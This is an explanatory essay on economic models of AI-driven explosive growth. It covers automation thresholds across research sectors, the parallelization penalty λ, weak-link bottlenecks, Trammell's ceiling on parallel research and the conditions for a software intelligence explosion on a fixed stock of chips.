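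AI does a share of workers' tasks in each sector: f_Y in goods, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in general research. The returns to research are r_S, r_H and r_A. Here the capital share α stays at its present value, because f_Y measures the automation of production.

To see how the feedback works, suppose the amount of AI labor rises by 1%. This amount depends on how much the economy has spent on chips, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how efficiently software uses that power. The increase raises all three:

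- In software research, total research input rises by f_S%, which eventually makes software r_S f_S% more efficient.
- In hardware research, the same reasoning gives r_H f_H% more computing power per dollar.
- In general research, technology eventually improves by r_A f_A%. Output rises by r_A f_A/(1−α)% once the capital stock has caught up, and spending on chips rises with it.
- In goods production, output rises by f_Y%, again after capital has caught up, and this too pays for more chips.

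AI labor therefore rises by a further percentage equal to the sum of the four effects. If that is more than the original 1%, each round of feedback is larger than the last. Growth explodes if

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α) > 1

If AI does nothing in software or hardware research, only the first and last terms remain. The condition is then the same as Γ > 1 in the one-sector model, with a capital share that automation has raised from α to α + f_Y(1−α).

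The general version allows any number of sectors and any links between them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin, Trammell and colleagues, 2026) restates its condition in terms of a matrix. Each entry gives the percentage by which one stock accumulates faster when another stock is 1% larger, and growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. When every loop passes through AI labor, as in the four-sector case, this condition reduces to the sum above.

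Each sector's λ appears in the condition only as part of its r, so halving λ in hardware research has the same effect on the threshold as doubling the rate at which hardware research gets harder. The penalty also matters more in some sectors. With 10% of tasks automated everywhere, halving λ in hardware research lowers the sum by 0.25, while halving it in general research lowers the sum by less than 0.03.

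These figures come from the paper's calibration, which sets r_S at about 1, r_H at 5 and r_A at 0.32. Labor's share of output is 0.6, so α is 0.4. If AI automates the same share f of tasks in every sector, the sum is

f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53) = 7.53 f

The total passes 1 when f reaches 13%, and hardware research supplies two thirds of it. Automating 20% of hardware research alone would be enough, as would automating 17% of both hardware and software research. Software research alone would have to be about 100% automated to reach the threshold. General research alone could not reach it, because full automation would contribute only 0.53.

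*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues for a wider audience, says that automating a hardware-research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in goods production. The condition gives a ratio of five for the same comparison. Ten is close to the ratio between hardware research and general research, which is 5 to 0.53, or about 9.4.

The column also stresses that the effects of automation build up unevenly. Automating 8% of tasks doubles long-run growth, and automating only another 5% makes growth explode. At 8% the sum is 0.6, so feedback multiplies AI's initial effect by 2.5. At 12% the sum is 0.9 and the multiplier is about ten. An economy could therefore get most of the way to the threshold while its growth looked fast but manageable.

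To estimate the timing, Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. If software research is fully automated and 5% of tasks are automated in the other sectors, output in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. The sum in that scenario is about 1.33. Full automation of software research brings the sum to the threshold, and the small amounts of automation in other sectors push it above.

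### The thresholds with heavier penalties

The next table shows the thresholds for smaller values of λ in both software and hardware research. It keeps β the same, so r falls in proportion to λ, and it leaves general research unchanged.

| What AI automates | Original λ | λ halved | λ cut to a quarter | λ close to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% | 22% | 33% | 65% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 33% | 67% | no explosion |
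| Hardware research only | 20% | 40% | 80% | no explosion |
| Software research only | 100% | no explosion | no explosion | no explosion |

The threshold in the top row rises slowly as λ in software and hardware falls, reaching 50% of tasks in every sector only when λ is about thirteen times smaller. Even if extra researchers in those two fields were useless, growth would explode once AI did 65% of the work in production and general research. A penalty in software and hardware can therefore delay an explosion until AI does much more of the economy's work, but it cannot prevent one if automation becomes complete.

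The penalty matters more if AI automates only software and hardware research. Once λ is less than one sixth of its original value, r_S and r_H add up to less than 1, so growth cannot explode through those two fields at any level of automation.

The six-year scenario is the most sensitive to λ. Halving λ in software and hardware lowers the scenario's sum from 1.33 to 0.70, which rules out an explosion, and a reduction of just over a quarter would be enough. With λ halved and software research fully automated, the other sectors would have to be about 12% automated to reach the threshold, but the simulation assumes 5%. In the fully automated economy with a land share of 5%, growth explodes unless λ is less than a sixth of its estimated value. Arguing for an explosion in the next few years therefore requires a much better measurement of λ than arguing for one in an economy where machines do everything.

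The same applies to hardware's r, which is the main reason the threshold is as low as 13%. If hardware research had the economy-wide r of 0.32, the threshold for automation in every sector would be 35%.

As in the one-sector model, a smaller λ delays an explosion even when r stays the same. If λ and β were both halved in all three research sectors, an economy with the same initial growth rates could take up to about twice as long to explode. The six-year figure therefore depends on λ and β separately, although the threshold does not.

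Davidson and colleagues present their result as showing that an explosion is possible, and they describe the simulation as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration. Their 13% threshold assumes that work only people can do never becomes a bottleneck, although they consider such bottlenecks important. They add that the explosion may take many decades close to the threshold, and that physical limits on building computers or a slow spread of automation to new tasks could slow the process.

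### How strong the feedback is today

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of one part of this feedback, in which better algorithms make AI models more capable and more capable models help find better algorithms. They leave out the loops that run through output and investment, which they expect to be slower. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the returns to research, the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

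They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single score. In their calibration, the loop reaches the threshold if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, so the loop has roughly 0.6 of the strength it needs. Because the returns to research multiply the other two quantities, halving λ would reduce this to 0.3 and raise the required gain from 15% to about 30%.

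Cunningham and colleagues call the estimate rough and stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also find ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so the loop could pass the threshold soon. The investment loops they leave out would strengthen the feedback. These loops can work inside a single company, where revenue from better models pays for more chips, long before AI visibly affects national output.

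But stronger feedback in AI research may not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI might improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, including much of software optimization, and slowly at most other work. In the four-sector model, this would mean a high f_S and low f_Y, f_H and f_A. The sum would then stay close to r_S, which is about 1, so a small error in measuring λ for software could change whether the model predicts explosive growth.

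National statistics show little sign of an explosion so far. Trammell and Korinek report that growth is not accelerating, that computers' share of the capital stock is not rising rapidly, and that capital's share of income has risen only modestly, if at all. They do not consider this strong evidence against an explosion that starts in research, because in the models such an explosion gives little advance warning in economic data.

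## The case that growth rises to a higher steady rate

The statistics look so ordinary partly because the feedback between technology and capital is very weak today. Growth explodes if the strength of the feedback, λf, exceeds the diminishing returns that counteract it, β(1−α). If λ is 1, an r of 0.32 implies a β of 3.1. Labor's share of output is 0.6, so diminishing returns are 3.1 × 0.6 = 1.86. Capital's share in research is 0.1, so feedback is only 0.1, and the loop gain, the ratio of feedback to diminishing returns, is about 0.05.

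The figure of 0.1 is uncertain, but this hardly matters here. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) puts equipment at 3% to 20% of research spending in American university science and engineering. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) uses one third for research in general, a share that includes buildings and materials as well as machines. Even one third would give a loop gain of only 0.18.

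Economists who expect faster steady growth think AI will strengthen this feedback a great deal but leave it below the threshold.

### Automating research alone

If AI takes over all research while people remain as important as ever in producing goods, the automated share f rises from 0.1 to 1, and the loop gain rises to 0.53. With population growth of 1% a year, steady growth of output per person roughly doubles, from 0.56% to 1.14%.

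Both rates are below the 1.8% a year that Americans are used to. Past growth was faster because the research workforce grew faster than the population. With human researchers alone, sustaining 1.8% would require research input to grow by 3.4% a year, which a population growing at 1% cannot supply forever. Fully automated research could therefore double the steady rate and still leave growth slower than it was in the twentieth century. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) raises the similar possibility that AI is the latest in a line of great ideas that have kept growth from slowing.

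A heavier parallelization penalty reduces both the steady rate and the gain from automation. If λ is 0.5 and β is still 3.1, automating research raises steady growth only from 0.27% to 0.36%, an increase of a third. If β is also halved, r is unchanged and growth still doubles.

### Research that depends more on computing power

Growth can also rise to a higher steady rate if AI takes over only part of research. Besiroglu and colleagues consider a milder change, in which scientists remain essential but deep learning, the neural-network method behind modern AI, makes research depend more on computing power. In their model technology improves only labor, so output per person grows as fast as technology, at a steady rate of

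r n / (1 − r f)

They assume that r f is below 1, which rules out an explosion. Their results therefore show how much growth could rise below the threshold, but are not evidence that the economy will stay below it.

Their estimate of f relies on the fact that a laboratory spending its budget efficiently divides it between computers and scientists in proportion to their exponents in the research equation. They estimate these exponents from 136 computer-vision models, published between 2012 and 2021, that classified images or located objects in them. For each model, they recorded the computing power used to train it and how much it improved the odds of a correct answer over the standard models of the time. Comparing models from the same year kept the stock of existing ideas roughly constant.

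Measuring the scientists' contribution was harder, because skill has no natural unit. Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to compress each team's record into a single number that predicted citations and journal quality. On papers outside the training set, this number explained more than 55% of the variation in those outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations.

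In the combined data, 1% more computing power goes with about 0.15% to 0.18% more progress, and 1% more human skill goes with 0.28% to 0.30% more. An efficient laboratory would therefore spend 34% to 37% of its budget on computing. The share is about 30% for image classification and above 40% for object detection when the two are estimated separately.

To turn these shares into growth rates, Besiroglu and colleagues use values from earlier studies, setting the exponent on scientists, λ(1−f), to 0.4 and β to 0.5. If all research became as capital-intensive as computer vision, their formula gives steady productivity growth of 2.1% to 2.4% a year. American productivity grew at 1.2% a year from 1948 to 2021 and at 0.8% after 2000.

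Much of this increase comes from an assumption about λ, the sum of the exponents on scientists and computing. The exponent on scientists stays at 0.4 while the exponent on computing rises, so λ rises from 0.44 when f is 0.1 to between 0.61 and 0.64. In this calculation, deep learning therefore lightens the parallelization penalty as well as automating research. If λ stayed at 0.44, the same rise in f would increase steady growth from just under 1% to about 1.3%.

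We cannot tell from the regressions whether λ would rise in this way. They show that a team with twice the computing power and twice the skill makes 34% to 39% more progress, but the penalty is about what happens when twice as many teams work at once. The size of the increase also depends on the low value of β. With a β of 3.1, the shift to deep learning would raise steady growth by about half, mostly because of the higher λ.

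Other evidence makes the forecast look optimistic in two respects. First, Benjamin Jones assumes that non-labor inputs already account for a third of research spending. If so, deep learning would not change the mix much, although the buildings and materials in that third are a poor stand-in for computers. Second, computers may be harder to substitute for scientists than the forecast assumes. Besiroglu and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 1, which is close to the estimates from their own data. But a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which Benjamin Jones cites, estimated how research inputs combine in hundreds of fields and found a typical elasticity of about one half. That study compared teams with different people, not different machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. If the lower figure does apply, extra computing power becomes less and less useful as it accumulates.

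### Weak links

Economists call tasks with a low elasticity of substitution complements. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call them weak links, because the scarcest ones limit total output. They set the elasticity between tasks to 0.3. At that elasticity, an infinite supply of software, which accounts for about 2% of the American economy, would raise output by less than 1%. Even infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than 20%.

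The history of computers fits this picture. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. Yet the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, because their price fell faster than their use grew.

Jones and Tonetti use the same reasoning to explain why the capital share as a whole has not fallen. Since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. With complementary tasks, this alone would have reduced capital's share of income, but machines also took over new tasks, which pushed the share back up. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, capital's share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42%, and productivity growth would have been 87% lower.

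These figures rely on ChatGPT's judgment of which tasks machines did in each decade. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between how fast machines improve and how fast people do shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Benjamin Jones applies the idea to research. Making research machines 1% better speeds up progress by 1% times their share of spending, or at most about 0.33% today. As machines improve, their share of spending falls, so further improvements add less. With an elasticity of one half, infinitely good machines would raise the pace of progress only 2.25-fold if people kept all their present tasks. If AI could do only half of the non-labor tasks, with microscopes, buildings and particle accelerators doing the rest, the pace would rise by 44%.

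Automating more tasks speeds up progress far more. If infinitely capable AI took over a quarter of the tasks human researchers do now, progress would be four times as fast, and if it took over 90%, progress would be 225 times as fast. For progress to be ten times as fast, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of these tasks.

Benjamin Jones's model has no parallelization penalty, since progress is proportional to the research budget. Adding one sharply raises the share of human research tasks that AI must take over to speed up progress tenfold. That share is 71% if λ is 0.7 and 92% if λ is 0.4. Slow-moving fields may also hold back the economy even when others advance quickly, a problem Jones calls a double bottleneck.

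A modest acceleration would still matter a great deal. Benjamin Jones points out that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, rather than about 15 times.

### How the penalty multiplies a shrinking share

When research tasks are complements, f is no longer a constant. Let b be the fraction of research tasks that machines do and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose that machines are equally good at every task they do, and measure K and L in units that can do the same amount of work. Research input is then

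R = [b^(1/σ) K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−b)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The automated share f is still the percentage by which R rises when K rises by 1%. It now satisfies

f/(1−f) = (b/(1−b))^(1/σ) × (L/K)^((1−σ)/σ)

If σ is one half, the last exponent is 1, so doubling AI labor while b stays the same halves the ratio of f to 1−f. For example, if f starts at 0.8, the ratio is 4, and a tenfold increase in AI labor reduces it to 0.4 and f to 0.29.

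A loop gain that is above 1 today can therefore fall below 1 later. How soon this happens depends on λ, because 1% more AI labor speeds up discovery by λf%. The next table assumes σ = 0.5, β = 1, a constant capital share of 0.4 in production, and an initial f of 0.8. The last column gives the increase in AI labor per human researcher that brings the loop gain down to 1.

| λ | Initial loop gain | f at which the loop gain is 1 | Increase in AI labor before that |
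|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.33 | 0.60 | 2.7-fold |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 0.75 | 1.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.86 | none: already below 1 |

All of these economies except the last meet the condition for an explosion at the start, but none explodes unless machines take over more tasks. With λ at 0.8, the feedback falls below the threshold after AI labor increases by only a third. In goods production, complementary tasks would reduce α in the same way and weaken the feedback further.

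### How fast automation has to be

Davidson and colleagues reply that their threshold still holds if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. The formula for f shows how fast that is. A rise in b pushes f up and a rise in K/L pushes it down. For f to stay constant,

growth rate of b/(1−b) = (1−σ) × growth rate of K/L

When machines already do most tasks, the share of tasks left to people must therefore shrink at 1−σ times the growth rate of AI labor per person. If σ is one half, that share must halve each time AI labor per person quadruples.

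This requirement is demanding at the current growth rate of computing power. If AI labor in research grew by 130% a year, as the stock of AI chips recently has, the share of research tasks left to people would have to shrink by about a third each year with σ at 0.5, or by 44% with σ at 0.3. A smaller λ raises the f that the economy needs to stay above the threshold, but it also slows growth, so slower automation is enough to keep f from falling.

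In an explosion the growth rate of capital keeps rising, so automation has to keep speeding up. If machines take over only a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, those tasks eventually hold back production. Leaving aside other improvements in technology, output per person then grows at x/(1−σ). Jones and Tonetti put x at 1.7% a year for American business since 1950, which gives growth of 2.4% a year when σ is 0.3. If x rose to 10%, growth would be 14% a year. A limit on the speed of automation can produce a higher steady rate even where r is large enough for an explosion.

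The speed of automation may itself depend on growth, because new ideas improve machines and higher wages make it worthwhile to use them. Jones and Tonetti include this effect in their simulations. In their main case, people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, and capital's share of income settles at a constant level. Growth explodes if their version of the loop gain is above 1:

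r × (e_L + e_K × α/(1−α))

Here e_L and e_K are the percentages by which a 1% larger stock of ideas improves people and machines at their tasks. With r at one third and values of e_L and e_K that match American business since 1950, the loop gain is 0.95. Growth eventually settles at 19% a year but is still only 2.5% in 2075. If machines everywhere improved as fast as those in the computer industry, the loop gain would be 2.06. Growth would approach 10% by 2040, and income would become infinite before 2060. In simulations that Charles Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the fast case is 13% in 2040.

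The slow case is too close to the threshold to show that growth would settle down. Jones and Tonetti's approximation from past data puts the loop gain above 1 if x exceeds about 1.75% a year, barely more than the 1.7% they measure. Their loop gain of 0.95 also depends on a long-run capital share of about 0.36, but the formula and parameters in their preliminary draft give a share of 0.41, which would raise the loop gain to about 1.1.

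Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1. Halving λ alone would halve both loop gains, to 0.48 and 1.03. But they fit the model to past growth, so if the penalty had always been heavier, each idea would have had to improve machines more, and the loop gains would be about the same. A penalty that becomes heavier as AI systems replace human researchers would reduce the loop gains.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to differing views of weak links. Part of the disagreement is about timing. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, so *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in the fast simulation. Charles Jones expects a gradual transition and cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the American military's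 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

Growth cannot explode, however fast automation is, if people must always do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that running a kindergarten classroom or comforting a confused patient at night may stay human work for decades. If 5% of tasks stayed human forever, infinite productivity in the other 95% would raise output only 3.6-fold when σ is 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In their slow case, the path that ends in an explosion and the path that ends in 0.5% growth are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so it would take a long time to find out whether such tasks exist.

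## The case that research can use only so many workers at once

Growth might fail to explode even if every task were eventually automated, because research may be unable to use all the available researchers at once. The models discussed so far include a parallelization penalty, but they hold λ constant regardless of the number of researchers, so every doubling of research input speeds up discovery by the same percentage. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this cannot be true for very large numbers of researchers, because only a finite number can do useful work with the tools available at any moment.

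Epoch AI published the article in July 2026 to accompany a longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. The objection also applies to Trammell's earlier survey with Korinek, because it uses a constant λ.

### The robot factory

Trammell gives the example of trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers join the project, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, then implement and test them, probably over several rounds, before productivity doubles.

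If λ is constant, enough engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, however heavy the parallelization penalty. Suppose 100 engineers would take ten years, which is about 526,000 times as long. If λ is 1, doubling productivity in ten minutes would take 526,000 times as many engineers, or about 53 million. If λ is 0.4, which is a heavier penalty, it would take about 20 quadrillion.

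In these models, every economy that explodes eventually doubles its technology in ten minutes or less. Nobody expects the equations to hold that far. But if research reaches a limit on how many workers it can use long before then, growth may stop accelerating while it is still fairly ordinary.

Trammell accepts that the limit can rise. An accurate enough simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once, and better robots could rebuild the factory faster. Trammell calls such tools, and ways of organizing research, "parallelization technology." Another example is the AI company Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computing power at once.

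### The scarcer of two inputs

In Trammell's proposal, effective research input is the scarcer of two things: the raw input, R, and parallelization technology, which we can call P. If we measure P as the largest research input that researchers can put to use, the research equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(1−β) min(R, P)^λ

As long as R is below P, this is the usual equation. Once R exceeds P, extra researchers add nothing until P rises. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers has been the more important constraint. Automated research could reverse this by making R grow extremely quickly.

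What happens next depends on how fast P improves. Trammell describes three cases in words, and we can find exact conditions for them by assuming that

growth rate of P = m + θ g_A

Here θ is the percentage by which P rises when technology improves by 1%. The constant m covers improvements that come from elsewhere, for example from a growing number of people who work on organizing research. When P is the scarcer input, the growth rate of technology is P^λ/A^β, and it changes as follows:

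growth rate of g_A = λm − β(1 − rθ) g_A

This is the equation for an economy without a ceiling, with rθ in place of the loop gain Γ and m in place of population growth. So if P stays scarce, growth explodes when rθ is above 1, and technology's growth rate settles at r m/(1 − rθ) when rθ is below 1.

The earlier example, with λ = 1, β = 1, fully automated research and a capital share of 0.4, illustrates the three cases. Its loop gain is 1.67 without a ceiling. On the explosive path, research input rises by 1.25% for every 1% improvement in technology. In the first two cases, population is constant, m is zero, and the first doubling of technology takes 20 years.

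If θ is 1.5, parallelization technology improves faster than research input grows, so the ceiling never limits research and the explosion still takes 126 years.

**The explosion is slower.** If θ is 1.1, research input outgrows the ceiling. If the ceiling already limits research at the start, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^0.1 instead of A^0.25. Each doubling then takes 7% less time than the one before, instead of 16% less, and the explosion takes about 300 years.

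**Growth rises to a higher steady rate.** When θ is 0.5 and both m and population growth are 1% a year, human researchers alone would raise technology by 1% a year and output per person by 1.7%. Automating research would make growth explode if there were no ceiling, but with the ceiling, these rates rise to 2% and 3.3% and stay there.

Trammell says the slower explosion occurs when parallelization technology improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs. In the notation used here, parallelization technology must improve more than 1/r times as fast as technology, because research input must grow 1/r times as fast as technology to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. The two statements agree when r is 1.

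The delay also depends on how far research input starts below the ceiling. If θ is 1.1 but the ceiling starts at four times the research input, technology improves about 10,000-fold before the ceiling matters, and the explosion takes 144 years instead of 300. A surge in research input could close that gap much sooner. If research input grew by 130% a year, as the stock of AI chips recently has, it would quadruple in 20 months.

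Trammell points out that raising the ceiling itself takes research. If P is scarce, a 1% higher ceiling allows 1% more research of every kind, including research on parallelization technology. This extra research eventually raises P by some percentage, r_P. If r_P is above 1, parallelization technology can improve explosively without advances elsewhere. If r_P is 0.32, the economy-wide figure for research, the feedback increases an initial improvement by only about half.

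### What a ceiling does to a fully automated economy

With a ceiling on research, the earlier result that any λ above zero leads to an explosion when α = 1 can also fail, because research may be unable to use all the extra input that the economy builds. If rθ is below 1, technology grows steadily at best, and output stays finite at every date.

Output still accelerates. Factories can build more robots and more factories even when additional researchers have nothing useful to do, and they do so faster as technology improves. Suppose saving adds 10% a year to the capital stock at today's technology, and depreciation is negligible. If technology improves at 2% a year, it triples in 55 years, and capital and output then grow at 30% a year. A limit on parallel research can therefore prevent explosive growth in the theoretical sense and still allow growth above 30% a year.

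### Steps that must follow one another

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research cannot use unlimited numbers of researchers. One is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some steps cannot begin until others have finished. Training an AI model, for example, means adjusting it many times, and each adjustment starts from the result of the last. More chips allow more training runs at once, but shortening a single run requires better technology, such as faster chips.

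Researchers have to run some experiments in sequence, using the results of early ones to choose later ones, because no laboratory could have enough chips to try every possible model at once. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

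Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs for leading models can take three months or more. They say developers can work around this delay by continuing to improve a model after its main training run, or by training more efficiently so that a given level of ability takes less computation. They add that it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that direct evidence is lacking on how much such delays would slow progress.

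A long training run limits the number of rounds in a year, but not how much each round achieves. Progress can still speed up a great deal if more researchers prepare each round better. It cannot explode in the theoretical sense of becoming infinitely fast, because that would require infinitely many rounds in a finite time or an infinite improvement in one of them.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that in other sciences, AI researchers could reuse existing data and direct people to run more experiments, often in parallel, before robots take over the laboratory work. This would help in fields that are short of experiments, but it would help less where each experiment has to wait for the previous one.

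### Coordinating a million researchers

Coordination also limits how many workers research can use at once. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicate plans, spread out over promising directions, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that many agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in AI capabilities.

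Better tools could relax this limit more easily than the limit from serial depth. Trammell notes that new copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge as existing ones, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Switching from human to AI researchers might therefore raise the limit a lot at once. But unless the limit then keeps rising, a fast-growing population of AI researchers will eventually reach it. Serial depth is harder to overcome because sharing information does not make a computation finish sooner. Finishing sooner requires faster hardware, methods with fewer steps, or simulators that replace slow physical tests.

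Coordination alone need not impose a ceiling. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models researchers who can make a discovery only once they have caught up with the latest knowledge. The more researchers there are, the more often each must stop to catch up. The share of work that goes into new discoveries falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of researchers, so total progress rises in proportion to √N. At any scale, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, so λ is constant at one half.

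The model's assumptions favor large communities, though. A researcher can catch up in a single step, however far behind, and the next discovery can follow immediately after the last. The model shows that having to keep up with others can produce a constant penalty, but it leaves out the delays that stop the robot factory from doubling its productivity in ten minutes.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds a ceiling on research capacity for a different reason. In its model, a fixed number of human researchers share the tasks of AI research with AI that runs on a fixed stock of computing power. AI can become more efficient, doing more work per unit of computing power, or more capable, able to do a larger share of the tasks. Its share always stays below 100%, so the tasks left to humans set the ceiling, and only gains in capability raise it. If research needs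 all tasks in fixed proportions, for example, raising AI's share from 90% to 95% doubles the ceiling, because the same people have half as many tasks to cover. Capability has the same role here as Trammell's parallelization technology, although the shortage is of human labor rather than ways to work in parallel.

### Why past growth no longer settles the question

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but concludes that the usual evidence for one is incomplete, especially as a guide to timing. Limits on parallel work may not prevent an explosion, or even delay it. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), an Epoch AI newsletter that announced the work, puts more weight on the possibility that such limits prevent one altogether.

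The usual evidence is r, the ratio of a technology's rate of improvement to the growth rate of its research input. In the conventional model, growth in AI software that improves itself explodes if r is above 1. If r is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, growth does not explode in either the conventional model or Trammell's, because Trammell's ceiling on how many researchers can work at once can only reduce the effect of adding more.

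A high r is no longer enough to determine whether growth explodes. While researchers are scarce, growth depends on R, λ and β, and the ceiling has no effect. Two economies, one with a θ of 1.5 and the other with a θ of 0.5, could therefore have identical histories until research input reached the ceiling, after which only one would explode.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the ceiling limits research and only better software raises it, growth can explode only if each 1% improvement in software raises the ceiling by more than 0.5% to 0.8%, depending on r. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how much the ceiling rises as software improves, and proposes measuring this by giving growing populations of AI agents the same research problem.

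Chan and colleagues, who include Tom Davidson, accept the main point. They cite Trammell's warning that the models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labor, and add that economists have tested them only against growth of a few percent a year. They still consider an intelligence explosion possible. AI could also do more than increase the number of researchers, and Trammell expects individual AI researchers to become more intelligent and more varied in how they think.

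### How far a constant λ can stretch

A constant λ can be a good approximation over one range and a very poor one beyond it. Suppose 5% of a project consists of steps that must be done in sequence, while any number of teams can share the other 95%. If one team needs 100 weeks, ten teams need 14.5, and no number of teams can finish in less than five. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Someone who had observed research speed only with one team and with ten teams would estimate λ at 0.84. The next table compares forecasts based on that estimate with the true speeds. The last column gives the percentage gain in speed from 1% more teams at each size.

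| Teams | True speed | Speed forecast with λ = 0.84 | λ at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 48 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 328 | 0.02 |

The forecast is already almost three times too high at 100 teams. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a more gradual version of the same idea, in which AI researchers begin with the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel, so the remaining ones become harder to divide.

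Assuming a constant λ is safer when research grows slowly, because tools and organizations have time to adapt. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold. An estimate of λ from such a period may include the benefit of improvements in parallelization technology made during it. The estimate should still work reasonably well in scenarios where research input grows by a few percent a year, provided those improvements continue.

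Forecasts of explosive growth cover a much wider range. In the economy used for the three cases, research input has to rise 100,000-fold before technology improves ten times as fast as at the start. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if there were no bottlenecks, which implies about 360 times as many AI researchers by then. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes a λ of 0.75 while the number of effective researchers grows fivefold a year for a decade, or almost ten million-fold in total. The simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also includes diminishing returns to parallel labor as one of its main parameters.

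The first jump in research input could be the largest test of a constant λ. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches human experts at today's running costs, OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies employ thousands. If research input rose 5,000-fold as a result, a year's progress would take 12 days with a λ of 0.4 and 15 hours with a λ of 0.75. The actual rise would be smaller, because the new researchers would have to share the same computers for their experiments. But even 12 days is much shorter than a three-month training run.

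## AI software improving itself on a fixed stock of chips

The 20 million AI researchers that OpenAI's computers might run could try to make AI software more efficient. If they doubled its efficiency, the same computers could run 40 million. This feedback loop needs no new factories or power plants, so it could work much faster than one that runs through the whole economy. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps accelerating in this way on a fixed stock of chips.

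Explosive growth on a fixed stock of chips requires returns to research, r, above 1. Most central estimates of r for AI software are at or slightly above 1, but they fall well below 1 if experiments need computing power that AI labor cannot replace.

### The condition without new chips

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, measured by the number of AI researchers that one chip can run. S takes the place of A in the research equation:

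dS/dt = S^(1−β) R^λ

If AI does all the research, research input R is the number of chips times S. With a fixed number of chips, R is proportional to S, so

dS/dt = c S^(1−β+λ)

where the constant c depends on the number of chips. Dividing by S shows that software grows at the rate c S^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. Software then becomes infinitely efficient at a finite date.

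In an economy with fully automated research, growth explodes if r is above 1 − α, where α is the capital share. This condition is easier to meet than the one for software on a fixed stock of chips, because better technology also leads to more capital. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the capital stock by 1.67% if α is 0.4, and by 20% if α is 0.95. A 1% improvement in software provides 1% more AI researchers but no more chips. The economy-wide r of 0.32 would therefore be far too low for a software explosion, and the case for one depends on r being much higher for software.

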